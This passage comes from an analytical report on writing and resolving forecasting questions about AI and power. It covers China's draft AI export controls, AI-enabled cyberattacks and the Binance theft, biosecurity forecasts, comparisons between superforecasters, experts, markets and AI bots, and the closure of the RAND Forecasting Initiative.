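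The three answers shouldn't be averaged into one score, because a good result on models means little if the chip supply fails. A ministry that replaced an American model with a downloaded one would still need chips to run it, probably American ones. Japan would also rely on China for its next replacement model.

### China's draft controls as an indicator

A supplier's own behaviour can show whether it expects to have leverage. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in a wider draft covering 40. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that the draft would ban 14 of the 40 and restrict 26. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, gives details:

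- Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents designed for national defence.
- Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion.

The draft suggests that Beijing thinks it has something others want. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times similarly say that China, which used to import technology, now also exports it. But a government would also restrict exports to stop secrets leaking or to keep dangerous tools from criminals, and the commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

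Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance to the claim that Beijing expects leverage over foreign users. She thinks Beijing would have had a 70% chance of publishing such a draft if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Bayes' rule gives 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.25) ≈ 58%, so the draft should raise her estimate by only eight percentage points.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through apps, websites or programming interfaces. These are the easiest kinds of access to cut off, so exempting them counts against the idea that the controls are meant to give China leverage over foreign users, at least for now. But the exemption also favours access that the supplier controls. A company in Tokyo that uses a Chinese model over the internet can lose it overnight, which couldn't happen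 if it had downloaded the weights. The draft also excludes technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which weakens the suspicion that the rules are meant to keep foreign users dependent but doesn't remove it.

A better question is therefore whether Beijing will, by 31 December 2027, publish a rule that restricts foreigners' access to any Chinese model through apps, websites or programming interfaces. This is plausible, since AsiaOne also carries a Reuters report that Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. A rule that named a country would be even stronger evidence.

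The leverage could exist even if the question resolved "no." After the United States restricted exports to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2020, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked how many companies on a list of other Chinese chipmakers would face new US controls. The crowd gave "zero" a 64% chance, and the answer was zero. Those companies still depended on foreign equipment, and in 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls on it.

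## Worked example: is AI giving non-state actors more power?

Bremmer and Suleyman had companies in mind when they wrote that AI threatens the standing of states, while Guterres was talking about terrorists. Companies and terrorists are both non-state actors, a label for anyone who holds power without being a government, including criminal gangs and people acting alone. AI could strengthen some of them at the expense of others. For example, a company that stops criminals from using its models gains power over them.

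Each kind of actor therefore needs its own indicator:

| Actor | Indicator | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Private share of the world's AI computing capacity | 80% in 2025, up from 40% in 2019 |
| Criminal groups | Largest theft that officials blame on private criminals using AI | Depends on the criteria, as the Binance theft shows |
| Armed groups | Attacks in which UN investigators find that a group used AI-guided weapons | No standard count |
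| Individuals | Success rate of novices with AI, compared with novices without it | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without |

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the figures for individuals, which come from a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models. On these indicators, AI companies have gained a great deal and individuals have gained nothing measurable, so a single verdict on "non-state actors" would be wrong about one of these groups. The indicator for armed groups is the weakest, because a low count might only mean that investigators couldn't reach the attack sites.

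### Companies' computers

A rise from 40% to 80% means that companies went from owning two-thirds as much AI computing capacity as everyone else to owning four times as much. Epoch AI's dataset was far from complete, though, and governments have reasons to hide computers they use for intelligence or weapons work. A question about the largest sites avoids part of this problem, because a huge data centre is hard to hide:

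- **Title:** "How many of the world's ten largest AI data centres will a government own at the end of 2027?"
- **Criteria:** Rank the sites by the computing capacity in operation on 31 December 2027. The owner is whoever owns most of the chips. A company in which a state holds a majority counts as a government. Forecasters give the probability of none, one or two, and three or more.
- **Source:** Epoch AI's public data on AI data centres, which the organisers save on 31 March 2028. If the data don't name an owner, use the operator's own published accounts.
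- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027.
- **Base rate:** If governments own 20% of capacity and each site is an independent draw, the chance of "none" is 0.8¹⁰ = 11%. If they own 5%, it is 0.95¹⁰ = 60%. The lower share is probably the better guide, because five American companies alone held 71% of capacity at the end of 2025.

An answer of "None" would support the claim that companies control more of this resource than governments do. It would be weak evidence that companies can refuse a government's orders, since Washington could blacklist Anthropic no matter how many chips it used.

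### What models can do and what attackers do

Capability indicators measure what people could do with AI under test conditions, and use indicators count what people have done with it. In cybersecurity, these indicators diverged in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a range called The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended, in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

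| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At $168 a run, price would no longer stop a small gang from using the model. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Twelve successes against one network are also weak evidence that attacks on other networks would succeed.

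A gang would need to get around the safeguards or wait for a downloadable model of similar ability. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore matters for non-state actors too, and Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tests suggest that the lag may be longer for hacking.

The success rate on this range can't rise further, so a question about the median cost of a successful run would stay informative for longer.

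Counts of software vulnerabilities, the flaws attackers can exploit, let us compare capability with use. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published that year, more than double the total for 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026), from a security firm that tracks attacks, found that the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published.

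The share of published flaws that were exploited must have fallen from about 1.8% to 1.4%, because the number published rose by 45% from the previous six months and the number exploited by 10%. A steady share would have been more alarming, because exploited flaws would have risen as fast as published ones. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar gap over a full year, with published flaws up 105% and additions to the US government's list of exploited ones up 37%.

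According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 422 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025, about 1%. Comparing this with the 1.4% for 2026 doesn't show a rise, because the 1.4% also includes older flaws that attackers exploited for the first time. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 148 were more than a year old.

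The total also grew for reasons other than AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites backlogs being cleared by the bodies that issue vulnerability numbers, and open-source projects being examined closely for the first time. More organisations are also now allowed to issue the numbers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones because the wider rules inflate only the published count. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the counts down by reporting organisation, so a researcher could partly correct for this by leaving out organisations that began reporting recently.

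The counts therefore support the claim that people are finding and recording many more flaws. They don't show that attackers have gained as much. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. It also cautions that exploitation often comes months or years after publication. Comparing like with like requires the same waiting period for every group of flaws:

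- **Title:** "How many software vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2027 will attackers exploit within 31 days?"
- **Criteria:** Count every vulnerability for which VulnCheck's earliest evidence of exploitation dates from no later than 31 days after publication. Forecasters give the probability that there will be at least 225, 300 and 400.
- **Source:** VulnCheck's catalogue, which the organisers save on 30 September 2027. Annul the question if the catalogue closes. The US government's list is a poor fall-back, because it included only 12 of the 61 flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's own test machines.
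- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027.
- **Base rate:** About 200 in the first half of 2026, which VulnCheck describes as in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Chance alone would typically move a count of 200 by about 14, the square root of 200.

An answer near 200 would count against the claim that AI is making attackers much more powerful. An answer above 300 would suggest that some attackers had gained power, but it wouldn't show whether they were criminals or government hackers, or whether they had used AI.

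### Who robbed Binance?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Suppose a forecasting website had asked in June, "Will hackers use AI to steal more than $1 billion in the second half of 2026?" Someone who thinks of hackers as criminals rather than state agents might have considered this a good test of whether AI strengthens non-state actors.

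The question would probably have resolved "yes". Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, listed "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods. But Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI said North Korea "was responsible", and North Korea is a state. According to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), the AI tool involved was Binance's own internal tool. The theft is evidence that a company's AI can expose it to attack, which is a different claim from AI giving private criminals more power.

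Every part of the question needs repair:

| Wording | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Hackers" | Covers government hackers | Exclude any theft that a national agency links to a state |
| "Use AI" | Covers the victim's AI | Require an AI system that the attackers obtained for themselves |
| "In the second half of 2026" | The breach began in June, but the theft came in October | Go by the day the money left the victim's accounts |

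The June date comes from The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). North Korea denies the theft, but that shouldn't change the answer, because almost any government would deny it. Excluding every theft that an agency links to a state will miss some crimes by private groups, which is acceptable because it keeps most state operations out of the count.

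One wrong decision here could greatly distort an indicator based on money. If private criminals using AI had stolen $500 million in all other cases in 2026, adding the Binance theft would raise the total to $6.8 billion, almost 14 times as much.

The resolution date also matters. The FBI named North Korea two days after the theft, and Binance published its detailed account on 3 November. Someone resolving the question on 30 October would not have known who was responsible or whose AI was involved, and most investigations take longer than this one did.

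### A series of thresholds

A question about one catastrophe will almost always resolve "no", and the answer will teach us little. A series of thresholds includes smaller events that happen more often:

- **Title:** "How large will the biggest theft in 2027 be that officials blame on private criminals using AI?"
- **Criteria:** A national police force or prosecutor must state publicly that private criminals carried out the theft and that they used an AI system they had obtained for themselves. The three repairs above apply. Forecasters give the probability that the value, on the day of the theft, will be at least $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion.
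- **Source:** Published statements and charges. A resolution council decides unclear cases.
- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027. The question resolves on 31 December 2028, which leaves at least a year for investigations.
- **Base rate:** Apply the same criteria to every year from 2023 to 2026. Binance doesn't count.

If this search finds no qualifying theft above $1 billion, adding an imaginary success and failure to the four years would give (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 17%. For a rare event, that number comes almost entirely from the imaginary success. The smaller thresholds provide better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds eight thefts above $10 million and two above $100 million, so that each tenfold step leaves a quarter as many. The pattern implies half a theft above $1 billion every four years, or 0.125 a year, and the chance of at least one in 2027 is:

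1 − e^(−0.125) = 12%

The pattern might not hold for the largest thefts, because stealing $1 billion may require skills that the gangs behind the smaller thefts don't have.

Asking about several thresholds can also reveal disagreements that a single question would hide. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a forecasting tournament about existential risks. Compared with superforecasters, biosecurity experts expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people but fewer that kill at least 100,000, so which group seems more worried depends on the threshold in the question.

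Secrecy affects every threshold. If criminals commit ten thefts a year and the authorities announce four of them in time, a new disclosure law could double the count to eight without any change in crime. Secrecy also leaves some doubt after a "no". If a theft above the threshold has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of being announced in time, then after a "no" there is still a 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 11% chance that one took place. The title therefore refers to what officials will blame on criminals, and the result should be reported in the same words.

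### The 2025 biosecurity forecast

For the worst kinds of misuse there may be no smaller events to count, so researchers ask experts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under several hypothetical ones. The median expert's answers included:

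| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do advanced virus work | 1.25% |
| The same, but with stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by suppliers of genetic material | 0.4% |

The generalists' results were similar. These forecasts are only loosely about small groups, because "human-caused" could also include states. In a later survey with a similar question, the institute's definition also covered accidents. Some of the experts attend workshops on AI and biosecurity and may worry more than other biologists.

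The outcome in 2028 will provide little evidence about how accurate the risk estimates are. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without an epidemic would lower the probability she assigns to the higher figure from 50% to 49.7%, and it would take about 57 such years to lower it to 33%. The value-of-information formula scores this question at 0.003 bits, compared with 0.185 for the question about governments lifting restrictions on AI models.

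The forecasts about the conditions were much easier to check. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the experts' answers mean their estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the second panel had a different mix of people and its question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that people will change their minds as much as they say they will.

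The second panel also forecast the results of the trial with novices, which the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 people over eight weeks. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices to finish three laboratory tasks with only the internet and 27% to finish them with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Parry and colleagues report that 65 of the forecasters estimated the risk again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

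AI had therefore passed a hard written test without measurably helping novices in the lab. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it may understate what later ones can do. For a repeat with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk in 2028 would rise to 0.7% if a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. A repeat would take months, and its result would be far more informative than another year without an epidemic.

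## Choosing who forecasts, and what tournaments have shown

Once a question is written, its organisers can put it to an open crowd, hire superforecasters, assemble a panel of experts, follow a prediction market or run a language model. The prices differ greatly. Metaculus offers $5,000 in prizes for a whole season of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on topical questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the most successful entrants in one Metaculus tournament for language-model bots spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, monthly forecasts on 12 questions would cost about $200 a year.

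| Forecasters | Cost | Questions they suit |
|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | Prizes, and time to attract people | Public events that will resolve within a year or so |
| Superforecasters | Thousands of dollars and several weeks | Questions with little data that matter to a decision |
| Expert panel | Fees or favours, and weeks of organising | Technical questions, and suggestions for new ones |
| Prediction market | Nothing, if the market already exists | Events that many people follow |
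| Language models | A dollar or two per question | Large sets of questions, frequent updates and anything with a data series |

### IARPA's tournament and its questions

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA had competing research teams forecast the same roughly 500 questions about world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two years. *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the project beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. After the first year the project put roughly the top 2% of its volunteers, the original superforecasters, in teams together. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that teams consistently beat individuals in the project's randomised trials.

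Most questions in IARPA's tournament ran for less than a year because the agency wanted answers soon. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that some people are good at short-range questions with clear answers, but it can't show that they are equally good at judging which country will lead in AI in 2035.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. With the 70% status-quo rate that Tetlock described, a person who gave every change a 30% chance would have scored 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. On calmer topics, where the status quo held 90% of the time, a person who gave every change a 10% chance would have scored 0.09 without knowing any more than the first. Brier scores from different tournaments are therefore not comparable, and a fair contest gives everyone the same questions.

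### Crowds and trend lines

Foretell's organisers at CSET compared their open crowd with the mechanical projections they used to calculate trend departures. The crowd was more accurate on average in both published versions of the results. In the version on the forecasting website, the crowd's average error on 16 resolved metrics was 0.28 and the projections' was 0.54, measured in widths of the confidence interval. The crowd was clearly closer on nine metrics and the projections on two, with five ties. The version on CSET's own site gives errors of 0.34 and 0.56, with eight wins for the crowd, three losses and five ties.

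Most of the crowd's advantage over the projections came from the three metrics that moved furthest from their trends: remote-work job postings, visas for Chinese nationals, and news articles about privacy and security. Without them, the gap in error shrinks from about 0.27 to 0.11. Forecasters could read about lockdowns, while the projections used only past figures. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. CSET checked earlier forecasts on the questions most at risk and found no material difference.

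The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Participants did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

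The two results are compatible. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, while Foretell's covered the start of a pandemic. A crowd is most useful when something has changed that the data don't show yet. Anyone asking a crowd for a number should publish the trend projection beside the forecast, because the projection takes little work and may be more accurate.

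### Prediction markets

A market forecast is free to anyone who can find a market on the right question. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with geopolitics the largest category. These markets had $3.8 billion in total trading, but most of it was in a small number of them, so the average was about $1.3 million and the median only $82,000.

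EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but the probabilities were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Good average calibration therefore gives little assurance about a forecast in one of those areas.

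Prediction markets suit events such as a summit or a ceasefire. But few people would trade on the share of Japan's Government Cloud that runs on Japanese services, and a price set by a handful of traders may be no better than a guess.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts about the same AI milestones in 2022. These are the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

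| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes. Multiplying them would be valid only if the outcomes were independent, and they aren't, because one mistake about the general speed of AI progress would spoil all four forecasts.

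The climate questions suggest a reason for caution about experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were closer on AI, where progress was fast, and further off on climate technology, where it was slow. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

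The tournament's organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risks to trust, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero. Doing well on the 2024 questions is therefore not a reason to trust an expert more about 2100.

Experts may still gain from working together. RAND's Delphi panel on Chinese lithography was slightly more accurate than its crowd, but that comparison depended on a single outcome.

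### A habit of expecting too little

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned a tournament on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto (2023) analysed the crowd's forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. He used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The crowd didn't score better on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because even the least popular questions had about 25.

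The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and AI papers. Prieto doubts that these measures of computing power and papers are very informative about AI. Paper counts over six months may follow conference deadlines, and the computing questions relied partly on the TOP500 list, whose machines mostly run simulations. The question about Japan's chips uses the same list, so it has the same weakness.

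A survey that opened around the end of 2024 had a different crowd. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with two other groups, says that most of its 421 respondents came through a newsletter called AI Digest and its posts on X. Three-quarters of them put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10%. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 included:

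| Measure | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

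People who followed AI closely and expected fast progress predicted benchmark results well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would worry.

Part of the revenue error came from the question's background information, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting figure. The outdated figure may therefore explain about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year.

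In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated AI progress, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

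Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The newsletter's readers, who had fewer credentials on average, had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly several months before he made his forecast.

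Todd's ranking of forecasters comes from a period when AI sped up, which makes anyone who always predicts fast progress look better. Company leaders also had private information about their own models. The forecasters who expected slower progress were right about the wider economy, in that most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Thresholds set today

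This habit of expecting too little matters to anyone who sets thresholds by asking a few people for low, middle and high estimates. If they all guess too low, the outcome will exceed the highest threshold, and the resolution won't show by how much.

METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, is an example. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year seems to be on track. If a question writer had set thresholds at two, three and five hours, all three would probably resolve "yes", and a result of six hours would look the same as one of 20. Adding thresholds at 10 and 20 hours would have avoided this and taken each forecaster only a few more seconds.

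Thresholds for this kind of quantity should be spaced by ratios. Todd says one of his mistakes was overlooking that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same-sized step as a rise from 10% to 20%. This spacing works only while there is room above the top threshold, and a score of 94% leaves almost none. Questions about when AI will reach a given level, or about the lag between two countries, stay informative for longer.

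It is better not to move the middle line, because forecasters may already have corrected their mistakes. Todd thinks he had done so by the end of 2025, and he now suspects his forecast for 2026 revenue was too high. Adding lines on the fast side protects against the old bias without assuming it will continue.

The tournament results also don't justify raising thresholds on every AI question. Forecasters have overestimated growth in AI papers and public concern, as well as novices' success in the laboratory. Questions about military budgets or safety rules depend on governments, and these tournaments hardly tested forecasts of how fast governments act. On the question about China catching up, a forecaster who underestimates American and Chinese progress equally could still get the lag right.

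### How good are language models?

ForecastBench, an ongoing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by 10%, come from data series. In its first comparison, on 200 questions in 2024, the best AI model did about as well as the median member of the public, and superforecasters did clearly better (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

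In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. Nine months earlier, the institute's trend line had projected parity in November 2026, so even the people measuring AI forecasters slightly underestimated how fast they would improve.

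Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated. The institute warns that its statistical link between 2024 and 2026 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Copying market prices is the more serious problem for someone with a new question. On market questions, the systems can see the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it, according to Good Judgment. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 human and AI entrants that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. A system can score well by copying a good price, but it can't do that when a question has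 no market.

Data questions largely avoid this objection. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on resolved data questions in ForecastBench's preliminary results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons, so most of these questions had short deadlines.

Metaculus runs a fresher comparison. Each season its Pro forecasters, people with top records on the site, and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the bots' average score per question against the Pros. Zero means level and a negative number means that the Pros did better:

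| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging every bot would have erased the progress of the past two years.

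Bots have also done well against the public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in August, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his new view fit the standings in the summer Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places. An AI went on to win the Cup, the first to win a seasonal one, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

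Good Judgment replies with an example from September 2025, when its superforecasters were 100% sure that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates. The market's probability was in the low 90s, and an AI system's was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates, but the market's Brier score was less than 0.01 worse than the superforecasters', so one such decision is very weak evidence of superior judgment.

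On ordinary short-range questions, a good bot is now about as accurate as a top human and far cheaper. But Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts he spoke to still rated them below top superforecasters on these. Ana and Ben are making conditional forecasts when they estimate what they would believe after an event resolves "yes" or "no", which is another reason for them to rate their events themselves.

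The institute is also testing whether models can make causal forecasts. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position and change one thing. IARPA's FOCUS programme relied on simulations for the same reason, and the game has the same limits.

### Using more than one source

Organisers seldom have to pick only one kind of forecaster. To judge the future of American health aid in 2025, GiveWell (2025), which recommends charities, collected forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own staff and the Metaculus crowd, and also consulted language models. It concluded that large cuts were plausible and that nobody could forecast the changes with much confidence. If GiveWell had relied on one confident forecaster, it could have missed this uncertainty.

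An inexpensive approach to a cluster of questions on AI and power is to start with a trend projection and forecasts from two or three good bots on every question, then ask an open crowd. The money for superforecasters or experts can go to the few questions where those sources disagree, where there is no data series, or where the forecast is conditional. People who know how Beijing words its statements may notice something the others miss when forecasting whether both governments will commit to the same rule on military AI. The monthly lag between Chinese and American models comes from a public index, so a bot can update that forecast every week.

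People now use bots to help them forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But if five forecasters consult the same model, their agreement may reflect little more than that model's forecast. The organisers should therefore collect the human forecasts before showing anyone the model's, and publish both.

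### The end of the RAND Forecasting Initiative

The American programme that did most to connect public forecasting with government questions about technology no longer exists. Foretell started at Georgetown University in 2020. Its successor, INFER, began in 2022 at a University of Maryland intelligence and security laboratory, with seed money from Open Philanthropy, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND program update*. RAND took over the INFER brand in 2024 and relaunched it that September. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), the aim was to lead the world in crowd forecasting on critical US policy questions.

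In early 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still collecting forecasts on a question that would end in January 2027, but its website is now a read-only archive. The initiative reports 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons. It scored 298 of those questions, leaving more than a quarter unscored. RAND had never meant to score some of them, such as the lithography questions, and others had deadlines after the closure. Whether China will make a fast EUV machine before 2030 is still a good question, but the platform closed too early to record the answer.

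The archive gives no reason for the closure. Lack of money is an obvious possibility, since Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later closed its dedicated forecasting fund. But it had provided INFER's seed money years earlier, and RAND may have had other funders by the end. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the decision, because the archive still displays the forecasters' scores and RAND has kept working on the method. In a RAND paper, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that forecasting should complement intelligence analysts' existing methods, not replace them.

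The programme had three host institutions in about six years, and many claims about AI and power take longer than that to test. Organisers with a question that resolves in 2030 should keep their own copy of its rules and forecasts, and name someone outside the host platform who has agreed to resolve it.

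## Resolving the question, and how resolution fails

Some questions take five minutes to resolve. For example, a resolver can calculate the average lag between Chinese and American models from a table of scores and release dates. Others require judgement, such as the question on military AI in 2027, which asks whether texts from the US and Chinese governments describe the same limit. Forecasters who lose will want to know how the resolver reached the answer.

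### The steps of a resolution

The resolver should follow the same steps for every question and publish them before forecasting opens:

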